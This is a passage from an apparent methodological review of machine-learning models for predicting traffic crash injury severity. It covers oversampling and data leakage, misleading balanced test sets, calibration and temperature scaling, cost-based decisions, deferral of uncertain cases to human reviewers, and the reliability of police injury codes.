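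artificial crash = (1 − δ) × first crash + δ × neighbour

The method draws a new δ from the range 0 to 1 for each artificial crash.

Suppose one crash involved a 30-year-old driver on a 55 mph road, and its neighbour involved a 50-year-old driver on a 45 mph road. With δ = 0.25, the artificial crash has a 35-year-old driver and a speed limit of 52.5 mph.

Creating artificial crashes by interpolating between real ones suits ages and speeds better than categories. Virginia's crash data code clear weather as 1, fog as 3 and rain as 5, so a crash halfway between a clear one and a rainy one would be coded as fog. Analysts can avoid this by giving each kind of weather its own yes/no column, but then the artificial crash is half clear and half rainy. Li, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Synthetic Data Are Equal*, warn that artificial crashes can also fall close to the boundary between two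 classes or where the data contain hardly any real crashes, so nobody can tell whether their labels are right. Using data from 1,477 crashes involving automated vehicles, they trained several models on real crashes only and used them to reject the least credible artificial ones before the final training.

The order of the steps can distort test results more than the choice of technique. Suppose an analyst copies each of 100 severe crashes nine times and only then puts a random 20% of all the records into the test set. If one record of a severe crash is in the test set, the chance that the other nine are all there too is 0.2⁹, or about one in two million. Practically every severe crash in the test set therefore has an identical copy in the training set. A model that memorises its training data would classify nearly all of them correctly, even if the inputs were random numbers unrelated to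 injury.

SMOTE produces near-copies instead of exact ones, but using it before the split still puts closely related crashes in both the training and test sets. An artificial crash in the test set lies between two real crashes, and with a random 20% test set there is a 96% chance that at least one of those is in the training set. Some artificial crashes in the training set are also made from real crashes in the test set. Splitting first and oversampling only the training set avoids both problems. Majidi and colleagues did this, leaving the validation and test sets with the mix of injuries found in the records. In cross-validation, the analyst has to redo the oversampling in every round.

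Medical researchers check for information leakage when they assess prediction models. The review *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers* counts it as leakage to choose features or tune a model before splitting the data. The order of steps can also matter for crash data. Li and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kuo and others in which a model's performance depended on whether the data were balanced before or after feature selection.

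The order is unclear in *Crash Severity Prediction Using Deep Learning Approaches* (Koohfar and Kumar, 2025). Koohfar and Kumar studied 15,840 crashes on Interstate 64 in Virginia from 2015 to 2021, using a convolutional neural network (CNN), first developed for images, combined with a recurrent one (RNN), which handles sequences. They trained on 75% of the crashes and tested on the other 25%. There were 81 fatal crashes, 755 with a suspected serious injury, 3,307 with a minor or possible injury and 11,697 with no apparent injury. They count only the fatal crashes as severe, whereas the usual "KA" definition also includes suspected serious injuries, which would bring the total to 836.

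They generated artificial crashes until all the classes were about the same size. Raising the number of fatal crashes from 81 to 11,697 takes about 143 artificial crashes for each real one. They don't state whether they did this before or after splitting the data into training and test sets, and the combined model's accuracy of 72% is hard to interpret either way. If the test set kept the natural mix, predicting "no apparent injury" for every crash would have been about 74% accurate. If they balanced the data before splitting it, more than 99% of the fatal crashes in the test set were artificial, and many would have closely resembled crashes in the training set.

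### Test sets with too many severe crashes

A balanced test set is misleading even if it contains only real crashes and none of them has a copy in the training set. The reason is that precision depends on s, the share of crashes that are severe:

precision = recall × s / [recall × s + false-alarm rate × (1 − s)]

A model with a recall of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 10% has a precision of about 78% if a third of the crashes in the test set are severe. Its precision falls to about 3% if only 0.5% are severe, which is roughly the share of crashes on Interstate 64 that were fatal. In a test set of 30,000 crashes with 10,000 severe ones, the model correctly flags 7,000 crashes and wrongly flags 2,000. At the 0.5% rate, only 150 of 30,000 crashes are severe, and the model correctly flags 105 and wrongly flags 2,985. A dispatcher who expected 78% of the flags to be correct would soon stop trusting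 the model.

Saroj and colleagues tried three ways of sampling the Tennessee records, each with its own test set. The first was a random sample of 20,000 crashes. The second gave rural counties more weight by taking 210 crashes from every county except one, which had only 172. The third took 3,288 crashes from each of the five severity classes, because the state had only 3,288 fatal crashes in three years.

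| Sample | Test crashes | Fatal test crashes | Accuracy | Accuracy of always answering "no apparent injury" | Macro-F1 | Fatal F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 3,000 | 10 | 81.4% | 78.8% | 46.8% | 17.4% |
| By county | 2,940 | 22 | 79.1% | 78.1% | 46.3% | 26.7% |
| Balanced by severity | 2,465 | 493 | 58.0% | 20.0% | 57.7% | 65.9% |

Saroj and colleagues warn against treating the almost fourfold rise in F1 for fatal crashes after balancing as an equal improvement in the model's ability to recognise them, because both the training and test crashes changed. One in five crashes in the balanced test set was fatal, compared with one in 300 in the random one, and that difference alone raises precision and therefore F1.

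If the balanced model's F1 of 65.9% came from a precision and a recall of 65.9% each, the model wrongly called about 8.5% of the non-fatal crashes fatal. With fatal crashes at their statewide share of 0.53%, the same rates would give a precision of roughly 4%. Actual precision would probably be higher, because most crashes in the state injure nobody and are easier to tell from fatal ones than the injury crashes that make up three-quarters of the balanced set's non-fatal crashes. But even a false-alarm rate of 2% would give a precision of only 15%.

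The balanced sample is still useful because it has 493 fatal crashes, which makes its fatal score far more stable than one based on ten. Training on balanced data may also have helped, since it gave the model 2,302 fatal crashes to learn from, compared with 69 for the model trained on the random sample. To find out, Saroj and colleagues propose testing all three models on one untouched sample with the natural mix of severities, and on a second, balanced sample as a diagnostic.

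### Crashes and people missing from the data

In *Binary and Multi-Class Crash Severity Prediction* (Khanjar and Erfani, 2026), the mix of records comes from the database itself. The paper compares four methods, including random forest and XGBoost, on 745,326 records from 2015 to 2023. Each method was about 83% accurate at separating "fatal" from "no fatal". The records come from the Fatality Analysis Reporting System (FARS), which contains only crashes in which somebody died, so even the "no fatal" records come from fatal crashes.

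Khanjar and Erfani's records must mostly be units smaller than a crash, probably people or vehicles, although the two describe them as traffic accidents. There are too many records for each to be a separate fatal crash. About 43,000 people died on American roads in 2021, and even nine years at that rate would give fewer than 390,000 fatal crashes. If the records are people, "no fatal" means somebody who survived a crash that killed someone else.

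Dispatchers and road engineers do not start out knowing that someone died in a crash and then try to work out whether it was a particular person. Selecting only fatal crashes also creates patterns that do not hold for crashes in general. If a driver alone in a car hits a tree and nobody else is involved, the crash appears in FARS only if the driver died. A model could therefore learn that being alone in a single-vehicle crash is always fatal, although most such drivers survive. The 83% may be a fair measure of how well the models distinguish the dead from the survivors of fatal crashes, but it does not show how well they would distinguish fatal crashes from other crashes. Training and testing models for that task would require data that include crashes in which nobody died.

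Kentucky's crash records have no clear code for an uninjured person, and more than half of the people in crashes from 2019 to 2023 have no recorded severity. Majidi and colleagues first tried counting everyone in damage-only crashes as uninjured, but the models performed worse, so they left the uninjured out and predicted four levels, from possible injury to death.

Among these injured people, the models identified deaths much better than major injuries. On rural roads, the best model had an F1 score of 0.85 for the 118 deaths in the test set and 0.45 for the 349 major injuries, of which it identified 43%. Deaths may be easier to identify partly because an officer's narrative can mention them. The scores here are for models that use the narratives, and Majidi and colleagues report that adding them improved almost every model.

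A related paper, *From Prediction to Prevention* (2025), uses this kind of model to fill gaps in the same state's data. It trains the model on the roughly 32,000 records with a known severity, then predicts severity for the full set of about 67,000. The model has no "uninjured" category, so it assigns everyone at least a possible injury. Its score on the 32,000 doesn't show how often it mislabels uninjured people among the rest. Looking up the true outcomes for a random sample of the records with missing severity would be a better check.

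### Comparisons with simpler models

Developers of a new method usually report that it beats logistic regression, also called a logit model. The comparison is fair only if both models have the same training crashes, inputs and balancing, a similar amount of tuning, and comparable thresholds for flagging a crash as severe.

Balancing the training data can change test results in much the same way as lowering the threshold. If an analyst copies the severe crashes until there are ten times as many, the main effect on a logistic regression is to add about 2.3, the natural logarithm of 10, to every crash's total z. A crash with a 5% probability of severe injury then gets about 34%. The model ranks crashes much as it did before but flags far more of them, so its recall goes up and its accuracy goes down. Comparing it with a model trained on the natural mix is therefore mostly a comparison of two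 thresholds.

In the Interstate 64 study, logistic regression had an accuracy of 42%. Always predicting "no apparent injury" would be 74% accurate on the natural mix of crashes, so logistic regression is a weak baseline. Koohfar and Kumar report that the combined network was 71% more accurate than logistic regression, but balancing the data or fitting the regression poorly could explain most of that gap.

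Another problem is that the recall figures probably aren't comparable across models. The k-nearest-neighbours model, which gives each crash the most common severity among similar past crashes, has an accuracy of 71% and a recall of 25%. With four classes, a model that always gives the same answer also has an average recall of 25% if each class counts equally. For logistic regression and the decision tree, recall and accuracy are identical, which always happens when the average weights each class by its size or when all classes are equally common in the test set. The recalls were therefore probably averaged differently or measured on different test sets. If so, the claim that the combined network improved recall by 188% over k-nearest neighbours compares two different quantities.

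Other comparisons have produced smaller gaps. Koohfar and Kumar cite a 2019 study by AlMamlook and colleagues in which random forest was 75.5% accurate, while logistic regression and two other methods were between 73.1% and 74.5% accurate. The review *Recent Advances in Traffic Accident Analysis and Prediction* (2024) lists one study in which logistic regression worked best and others in which random forest did well. In Khanjar and Erfani's comparison, all four methods had nearly the same score, which suggests that the information in the records, not the choice of method, limited the scores.

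Combining many models doesn't guarantee a high score either. Roudnitski, in *Evaluating Road Crash Severity Prediction with Balanced Ensemble Models*, combined five tree ensembles to predict crash severity in New South Wales and got an area under the ROC curve of 0.68. This means the model ranks the more severe of two crashes higher 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Castellani and colleagues' logistic regression for Ohio scored about 0.85. The two studies used different data and definitions of severe, so the higher score doesn't show that logistic regression is better. A score means little without a baseline on the same crashes. Anowar, in *Predicting Injury Severity in Vehicle-Non-Motorist Crashes*, identifies inconsistent benchmarking as a problem in the field, and tested two traditional statistical models, four machine-learning classifiers and two neural networks on the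 same 12,563 Florida crashes under identical conditions.

The traditional baseline for crash-frequency models is the safety performance function. *Investigating the Applicability of Machine Learning* (2026), a report in Virginia Tech's repository, compares machine learning with a zero-inflated negative binomial model, a crash-count equation with an extra term for road segments that record no crashes. Machine learning halved the mean absolute error and raised R², the share of variation in crash counts that a model explains, from 0.22 to 0.90. The best model was ExtraTrees, a method similar to random forest.

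An R² of 0.90 is surprisingly high, because crash counts vary a lot by chance. Suppose the long-run average for each road segment is known, and across the network these averages have a mean of 2 crashes a year and a variance of 4. Chance adds a variance of about 2 to each year's counts, so even a model that predicted every segment's true average would explain only 4/6, or 67%, of the variation. If the analyst averages five years of counts, chance adds only 0.4 and the limit rises to 91%. The Virginia Tech report found that models built on multi-year averages did better than models built on single years, and gives fewer zeros as one reason. Part of the advantage would come from predicting a less noisy number. The comparison between 0.22 and 0.90 is fair only if both models predicted the same kind of count from the same inputs.

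A tree ensemble can also identify a segment by its exact length, curvature and traffic. If the training set includes other years of that segment, the model can reproduce the segment's crash history. That may be useful to an agency, but the fair comparison is then with a safety performance function combined with site history through empirical Bayes, because agencies already have that option.

The gain is also least certain on segments with many crashes, which are the ones network screening is supposed to find. The report found that errors grew with the number of crashes on a segment, and it suggests separate models for segments with many crashes. An agency that wanted to use such a model for screening would learn more from checking how many of the next year's 50 worst segments each method had ranked in its top 50.

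### Later years and other places

A random test set comes from the same years, roads and police forces as the training set. It shows how well the model would do on more crashes of the same kind, but most users want predictions for next year, and some want them for a place with no data of its own. *A systematic review of clinical health conditions predicted by machine learning* distinguishes temporal validation, which uses later data from the same source, from geographical validation, which uses data from elsewhere. The review rated models with neither as having a high risk of bias, except for some built on exceptionally large samples.

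In a later-year test, an analyst might train a model on crashes from 2019 to 2022 and test it on crashes from 2023. The score then includes the effects of new vehicles, new reporting rules and changes in how people drive. Majidi and colleagues want to predict injury severity in Kentucky months before the official data come out, which is typically late the following year. Their model would always be applied to a year it had not seen, so a later-year test would suit it. They had five years of data and could have held back the last one, but they mixed all five and split them at random.

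One of the few tests on crashes from a later year than the training data comes from Florida. The review *Road Crash Analysis and Modeling* cites a study by Shabab and others that fitted a model to crashes from 2011 to 2019 and allowed the effects of factors to change over time. The model's prediction accuracy for 2021 was between 55% and 78%. Without the same model's score on held-out crashes from before 2020, we can't tell how much of the error is due to the passage of time. The pandemic also began between the last training year and the test year, so the loss of accuracy might be smaller in a normal year.

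An unseen-county test leaves whole counties out of training and tests the model on them. Officers in one county may code injuries differently from officers in the next, so a model can learn local coding habits that don't apply elsewhere. The Tennessee county sample doesn't provide such a test because its training and test sets both drew on the same pool of crashes from across the state. With 95 counties, an analyst could run one by leaving out 19 at a time, which would test every county in five rounds.

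When a model is tested on another state's records, the forms, definitions and mix of injuries also differ. The mix alone can change the results greatly. In Zhao and colleagues' public data, 15.4% of the Illinois crashes, 3.8% of the Washington crashes and 2.7% of the Tennessee crashes were fatal or involved a serious injury. If a model had a recall of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 10% in all three states, its precision would be 56% in the Illinois data, 22% in the Washington data and 16% in the Tennessee data. The Illinois file may not reflect the state's true mix, but anyone who used it to choose a threshold would raise far too many alarms in Tennessee.

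Saroj and colleagues did not run this test. They used the Illinois and Washington data to check that the published software worked, then trained a new model on Tennessee crashes. This shows that another state can adopt the method if it has its own records and the staff to convert them. It is still unknown whether the Illinois model itself would work in Tennessee, or how much performance would drop in later years or unseen counties.

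States or countries without good crash records need a model trained elsewhere to predict accurately for them too. *An interpretable deep machine learning model for crash severity prediction* aims to build a universal model for countries with little or no crash data, and pools 276,000 crashes in equal numbers from the United States, Great Britain, Australia and Canada. A random test set from this pool would only measure performance in the four countries the model was trained on. A test suited to the paper's aim would train the model on three countries and predict the fourth, holding out each country in turn. Even then, good results in four wealthy, English-speaking countries would be weak evidence that the model works in a country where most of the injured were riding motorcycles.

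Tests on later years, unseen counties or other states appear to be uncommon. The Tennessee, Kentucky and Interstate 64 studies contain none, and all three leave it to future work to determine whether their models generalise. Mannering and colleagues made a similar complaint about traditional crash-frequency models in 2020. All three studies had at least three years of data and could have held back the last year, so cost doesn't explain the lack of later-year tests. A random split usually gives a higher score, so a developer who reports a later-year score will look worse next to competitors who don't. Agencies that buy or commission a model can change this by asking for the later-year score first and withholding the most recent year of records from the developer until the model is finished.

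## Leakage, calibrated probabilities and referral to human reviewers

Even a test on a later year overstates a model's ability if the inputs already reveal the crash's severity. An officer who writes that two people "were transported" to hospital has nearly stated how badly they were hurt, and a model can score well just by learning that phrase. This is outcome leakage, the use of information that would not yet exist when the decision has to be made. In *Toward Auditable and Calibrated AI for Dementia-Related Crash Severity Prediction*, Chhetri, Baitullah and Das (2026) measure how much leakage affects predictions for one set of Texas crashes. They also turn the predicted probabilities into decisions and flag uncertain cases for human review.

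Texas crash records have no code for dementia. Chhetri and colleagues searched about five million records from 2017 to 2025 for related terms, read the matching narratives, and kept 4,781 crashes in which the officer's account gave enough evidence that someone involved had dementia or a similar condition. The officers' accounts are not clinical diagnoses. The models sort the crashes into three classes: no injury (O), possible or minor injury (BC), and killed or seriously injured (KA). The test set has 718 crashes, of which 73 are KA, so classifying one KA crash differently changes KA recall by 1.4 percentage points.

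### Inputs that reveal the outcome

To control leakage, Chhetri and colleagues replaced phrases that could reveal crash severity with a neutral placeholder. They began with 22 expressions chosen in advance and added up to 75 words and phrases from the narratives. Each addition had to occur in at least five narratives, contain a word root related to severity or emergency response, and have log odds of at least 2.5, in either direction, for one of the three classes. This threshold means that the odds of the phrase appearing in that class are at least roughly 12 times those in the other two, or at most one-twelfth. A phrase found in 30% of KA narratives and 3% of the others would meet it, with log odds of 2.6, while one found in 20% and 3% would have log odds of 2.1 and stay in the text. The search found "university hospital" and "for possible injuries", which the initial list would have missed.

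| Model | Macro-F1, full text | Macro-F1, masked | KA recall, full text | KA recall, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrative only | 0.516 | 0.502 | 32.9% | 27.4% |
| Early fusion | 0.533 | 0.522 | 49.3% | 43.8% |
| Late fusion | 0.539 | 0.522 | 42.5% | 38.4% |
| Coded fields only | 0.452 | 0.452 | 56.2% | 56.2% |

Early fusion is one logistic regression trained on the coded fields and the narrative together. Late fusion averages the probabilities from two separate models, one trained on the coded fields and the other on the narrative. With masking, each of the three models that use narratives identified three or four fewer of the 73 KA crashes. Chhetri and colleagues conclude that the narratives contain useful information about the sequence of events as well as wording that reveals the result.

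That is plausible, but some leakage probably remains, and they call the masked text "leakage-controlled" rather than free of leakage. The placeholders may themselves be a clue to severity, because a narrative with four of them probably said a good deal about injuries or ambulances. Training a model on only the number of placeholders in each narrative would be an easy way to check whether that number predicts severity. A masked comparison would also help interpret the results from Kentucky, where Majidi and colleagues improved almost every model by adding narratives.

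Coded fields can leak too. Those in the Texas study contain no injury codes or counts, but they do include whether anyone was thrown from the vehicle and whether an airbag deployed. A dispatcher often knows neither when the call comes in. Anowar's models of Florida crashes with pedestrians and cyclists use both fields, along with the number of violations recorded against each person, which is among the strongest predictors of severity. If officers investigate more thoroughly after a serious crash, the number of violations is partly a result of the injury. For any use other than checking old records, developers should write down when each field first gets its value and drop every field that comes after the decision. (Leakage through oversampling, covered in the previous section, needs a different remedy.)

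### Two measures of calibration

Anowar notes that crash-severity studies almost never assess calibration. The most common summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). The analyst groups predictions by confidence, meaning the probability of the class the model considers likeliest, and compares each group's average confidence with the share of its predictions that were correct:

ECE = sum over groups of (group's share of predictions) × |average confidence − share correct|

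Suppose a model makes 60 predictions with an average confidence of 55% and gets 30 right, and 40 predictions with an average confidence of 80% and gets 28 right. Its accuracy is 50% in the first group and 70% in the second, which is 5 and 10 percentage points below its average confidence. Weighting these gaps by each group's share of the predictions gives an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07. The result depends somewhat on how the analyst groups the predictions.

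The Brier score uses the predicted probability of every class. For each crash, it adds up the squared differences between these probabilities and the actual outcome, coded as 1 for the class that occurred and 0 for the others. A prediction of 50% O, 30% BC and 20% KA scores 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38 if nobody was hurt and 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.64 = 0.98 if somebody died. The model's score is the average over all crashes, and lower is better.

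A low ECE does not make a model useful. In the Texas study, DistilBERT, a small language model, had the lowest ECE on masked text (0.024) but missed 56 of the 73 KA crashes. A good Brier score is harder to achieve because it also depends on how well the model separates the severity classes. A model that gave every test crash the same three probabilities, equal to the classes' shares of the test set, would have an ECE of about zero but a Brier score of 0.57.

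A model can classify crashes well but give poor probabilities. Gemma, a general-purpose language model that Chhetri and colleagues prompted without training it, had the highest macro-F1 on masked text (0.545) and found 46 of the 73 KA crashes, but its Brier score of 0.607 was worse than that of the fixed probabilities. In Florida, random forest and LightGBM, another tree ensemble, had the best macro-F1 scores for three levels of severity but two of the three worst Brier scores. For the simpler choice between severe and not severe, Anowar compares the models with a naive score of about 0.165, which a model would get by giving every crash a 0% chance of being severe. Giving every crash the average chance of 16.5% would score 0.138, so random forest's 0.130 is only a small improvement.

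### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling corrects probabilities that are generally too extreme or not extreme enough. It raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

new probability of a class = p^(1/T) / (sum of p^(1/T) over all classes)

Analysts normally choose T on the validation set. With T = 2, probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10% become 52%, 28% and 20%. A T below 1 would push them further apart.

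Chhetri and colleagues applied temperature scaling to the late-fusion model trained on masked text. Its ECE fell from 0.089 to 0.033 and its Brier score from 0.535 to 0.520. No predicted class changed, so accuracy, macro-F1 and recall stayed the same, because raising the three class probabilities to the same positive power leaves the largest one largest. The scaling helps only people who use the probabilities themselves, for example to set a threshold or decide which cases to check.

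A model with an ECE of 0.033 can still give wrong KA probabilities. The scaled model's precision and recall imply that it labelled 100 test crashes KA and was correct about 28. With three classes, the most likely class must have a probability of at least a third, so the average KA probability for those 100 crashes was above 33%, yet only about 28% of them were KA. A likely reason is that the text model gave extra weight to rare classes in training, which raises their probabilities much as oversampling does. Temperature scaling cannot lower the KA probabilities separately because it applies the same number to every class.

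Platt scaling can correct probabilities that are too high or too low on average, at least for yes/no predictions, because it adds a constant as well as stretching or shrinking the scale. *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* tests it on a commercial model, Jev, that reads Texas crash narratives and gives the probability that each one mentions a factor such as phone use or fatigue. The average probability was 4.8%, but human coders found the factors in only 2.7% of cases. Platt scaling, fitted to half of the narratives the coders had read and tested on the other half, cut the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.023 to 0.007. The correction took 2,416 usable human judgments. Some of the original error came from rounding, because the model reported probabilities in steps of 1% and never gave zero. A severity model that never gave a probability below 1% would predict at least 1,000 fatal crashes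 among 100,000, but Tennessee's rate would give about 530.

### Choosing the least costly class

The simplest way to turn probabilities into a decision is to pick the likeliest class. Chhetri and colleagues also tried a rule that gives each kind of mistake a cost and picks the class with the lowest expected cost. Here is how it works for a crash with probabilities of 50% for O, 30% for BC and 20% for KA:

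| Prediction | Cost if truly O | Cost if truly BC | Cost if truly KA | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O | 0 | 1 | 5 | 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.3 |
| BC | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0.5 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.1 |
| KA | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 × 2 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.6 |

The rule predicts BC, although O is the most likely class. Predicting O would be right half the time, but the 20% chance of a KA crash makes that prediction too risky at these costs.

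Chhetri and colleagues chose the costs themselves to express which mistakes are worse, rather than estimating them from money or medical outcomes. The resulting rule is less cautious than the 20% threshold used in trauma care. Calling a KA crash BC has only 1.5 times the cost of calling a BC crash KA, so when O has zero probability, the rule predicts KA only if its probability is above 40%. Even with the most favourable split between O and BC, KA needs a probability of at least 27%. An ambulance service would have to set its own costs.

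On the test set, the rule changed about 31% of the late-fusion model's labels and found 35 KA crashes instead of 28. The average cost per crash fell only from 0.675 to 0.671 because extra false alarms offset almost all of the gain. Chhetri and colleagues then varied the two costs of missing a KA crash. The rule's cost was 11.2% lower than that of picking the most likely class when they reduced these values from 3 and 5 to 2 and 3, but 9.5% higher when they raised them to 5 and 8.

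The last result is odd because, if the probabilities were correct, no other way of using them would have a lower average cost than this rule. Chance may explain some of the loss, since there are only 73 KA crashes, but a loss would also be expected if the KA probabilities were too high. Before using costs, an agency should check the calibration of each class, especially the most serious one.

### Withholding uncertain predictions

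In selective deferral, the model classifies the cases where its confidence is high, and the rest go to a person. Chhetri and colleagues ranked the test crashes by the model's confidence and withheld the lowest 10%, 20% or 30%. Coverage is the share of crashes that the model still classifies. The numbers below for KA crashes found are calculated from the recall figures.

| Coverage | Withheld | KA withheld | KA found among the rest | KA recall among the rest | Macro-F1 among the rest | Average cost among the rest |
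|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 28 of 73 | 38.4% | 0.522 | 0.675 |
| 80% | 144 | 16 | 21 of 57 | 36.8% | 0.560 | 0.601 |
| 70% | 215 | 25 | 19 of 48 | 39.6% | 0.573 | 0.577 |

Macro-F1 and cost improve because the hardest cases are removed from the test, while recall for KA crashes barely changes. At 80% coverage, the model still misses 36 severe crashes that no reviewer would see. Withholding 144 crashes ranked by confidence caught 16 of the 73 severe crashes, while withholding 144 at random would have caught about 15. This weakens Chhetri and colleagues' claim that deferral captures a meaningful share of the severe, ambiguous cases.

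Even if reviewers recognised all 16 withheld KA crashes, the total found would rise to only 37 of 73 (51%). At 70% coverage, perfect reviewers would bring the total to 44. Gemma found 46 without reviewers, but it raised about 100 false alarms, compared with 72 for late fusion.

One reason for the weak result is that late fusion's average confidence is nearly as high when it is wrong (56%) as when it is right (62%). Another is that confidence in the most likely class is a poor guide to the danger of a mistake. For example, one crash might have probabilities of 70% O, 5% BC and 25% KA, and another 45% O, 50% BC and 5% KA. The second goes to a reviewer first because its highest probability is only 50%. But at the study's costs, the expected cost of labelling the first crash O is 1.3, compared with 0.6 for labelling the second BC. Chhetri and colleagues suggest that future systems combine confidence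 with expected cost, the uncertainty of each class and the time reviewers have.

The same problem occurs with other kinds of classifiers. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) finds that withholding more predictions can even lower accuracy for the groups on which a model is already least accurate. *Classification with Abstention Under Class-Conditional Error Constraints* (2026) sets a separate error limit for each of two classes and withholds as few predictions as possible within those limits. When one class is rare, a model can meet a single limit on overall error while missing every case in that class. *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* gives the example of a factor mentioned in fewer than 5% of narratives, where a model that never flags the factor meets a 5% error target without any human review.

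### How reviewers might behave

Chhetri and colleagues did not test how accurate, fast or consistent reviewers would be. Late fusion's average cost on the 144 crashes withheld at 80% coverage is about 0.97, so referral would reduce the total cost of errors only if reviewers' average cost on those crashes were lower. They would probably need information that the model lacked, such as a follow-up call or a hospital record. Reviewers who read the original police report would see the masked phrases.

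Simulations of deferral usually assume that people decide as they would if there were no model. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this with 259 clinicians, who made treatment decisions for written cases of hospital patients with some combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, or none of them. For diagnoses on which the AI's prediction was usually wrong, the clinicians' treatment decisions were 62% accurate without AI, 50% accurate when they saw the predictions, and 55% accurate when the system withheld the predictions and said that it deferred to the clinician.

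The clinicians also made different mistakes after a deferral message. They failed to give a needed treatment 42% of the time, up from 31% when they worked alone and about the same as when they saw the wrong predictions. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took a withheld prediction as a sign that the disease was absent, even though every participant had confirmed in advance that it was not. The increase was 13 points among those who had never used such tools in practice and 2 points among those who had, but the study was too small to test that difference. The researchers also used the true diagnoses to withhold every wrong prediction, which no real system could do.

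Crash reviewers may behave differently, but as a rough illustration, if they missed 42% of the 16 withheld KA crashes, they would find about nine, for a total of 30. The model found 28 on its own, so an agency would have needed 144 reviews to find two more severe crashes.

Showing reviewers the model's prediction also risks leading them to accept its errors. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Dratsch and others in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from an AI. Wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

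The design of the review form also affects how many errors reviewers catch. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. When participants had to enter the correct value for any figure they rejected, they rejected fewer figures and missed more errors. Overall accuracy hardly changed, because they also rejected fewer correct figures. A bonus for the most accurate participants made no difference. Participants caught 82% of misspelled or invented numbers but only 31% of errors that required understanding the reporting rules. Deciding whether an injury counts as B or A is closer to the second task. A crash-review form that takes one click to accept a code but requires a written justification to change it would probably discourage corrections.

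Reviewers also get tired and run out of time. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) uses data in which radiologists' recall dropped from 78% to 66% over 100 consecutive readings. *Queue & AI* (2026) models reviewers with a growing backlog. Because each minute spent on one case delays all the others, these reviewers let more medium-risk cases through unchecked when mistakes are also more common. Crash reviewers already have backlogs. In *AI and Decision Support Systems for Crash Preventability PAR Processing* (2024), Miller, Datta and colleagues describe how overburdened staff at the US agency that regulates trucking companies review police reports to decide whether crashes were preventable. They propose software that finds the relevant details in each report and leaves the decision to staff.

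The reviewers' workload depends mostly on the question they are asked. *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* estimates that checking flags for nine factors in Texas, to reach 90% agreement with the coded fields, would take 68,049 decisions a year across 61,994 narratives. Its coders took a median of 7.4 seconds per decision, so this would take about 140 hours a year. But those are simple questions about the content of a text, and the coders agreed on 99% of them. Checking only flagged records also can't reveal a factor that the model missed. Referring 20% of the state's roughly 558,000 narratives a year to reviewers to judge severity would mean about 112,000 reviews. At an assumed five minutes each, that is 9,300 hours, or about five full-time staff.

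The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that how much people over-rely on AI appears to vary with the task, the interface and their accountability, so an agency can't assume that a figure from radiology applies to crash review. It could run its own trial with old crashes whose outcomes it knows from hospital records. Reviewers would judge some cases with no model, some with a prediction and some with a message that the model had deferred, and the agency would compare how many severe injuries they missed in each condition. It should also test different wordings, because *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) found, using wildlife-conservation data, that people's accuracy depended on what they were told about the model's prediction and its decision to defer.

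### What an audit log must keep

A family may ask a year later why an agency's system classed a crash as BC. The log should therefore contain the three probabilities and the table of costs as well as the label, so that anyone can repeat the calculation and see whether BC had the highest probability or was chosen because of the cost rule. It should also include the probabilities before temperature scaling and the value of T, so that an auditor can tell an error in the model from an error in the correction.

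Chhetri and colleagues kept snapshots of the data, the lists of crashes in each split, the trained models, the settings, every prediction, and the calibration and deferral results. For the language models, they also saved the exact prompts and responses. These records are enough to check the experiment, but a working system needs more for each case. It needs the input exactly as it was when the prediction was made, because agencies amend police reports later. It also needs the mask version, the prediction time, the referral threshold and the action that followed.

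An agency can easily lose track of which version of the model it is using when an outside company runs it. *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* saved the identifier that the service returned with every call, so that an unannounced change could be detected. An agency could also run a fixed set of old crashes through the system every month and check whether the answers change.

For referred cases, the log should show who reviewed the crash, what information and predictions they saw, how long they took, what they decided and why. Ideally, reviewers record their own judgment before they see the model's prediction. Otherwise, agreement could mean that both were right or that the reviewer just accepted the prediction. Recording the earlier judgment also lets an agency count how often reviewers switched from a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the prediction.

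Such a log contains sensitive information, in this case about people who may have dementia, and removing names is not enough to protect them. In *Calibrated Decisions at Scale*, the state had already removed names and telephone numbers from the narratives, but an automated screen for remaining identifiers still held back 137 of the 640 narratives. Agencies therefore need to restrict access and decide how long to keep the full text, which may depend on any legal duty to give reasons for a decision.

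## How accurate the recorded injury severities are

Most of the tests described so far compare a model's predictions with the severity that a police officer recorded. A model trained on police records learns to predict what officers write. Officers judge injuries at the roadside, without scans and usually without medical training. Researchers check the recorded severities by linking police records to hospital records of the same people.

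### Police codes and hospital findings

In 2015, Beau Burdett and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin reported that about two-thirds of the "A" injuries in the state's crash records were less serious than the code implied. Burdett, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the Accuracy of “Serious Injury” Reporting*, repeated the comparison for 172,684 people in crashes from 2009 to 2016. They used the Maximum Abbreviated Injury Scale (MAIS), which is simply the grade of a person's worst injury on the hospital scale of 1 to 6, and counted 3 or more as serious. Leaving out the 1,184 deaths, their counts give these shares:

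| Police code | People | Medically serious (MAIS 3+) | Share serious |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 21,328 | 7,672 | 36.0% |
| B | 63,052 | 3,880 | 6.2% |
| C | 64,305 | 1,219 | 1.9% |
| O | 22,815 | 151 | 0.7% |
| Total | 171,500 | 12,922 | 7.5% |

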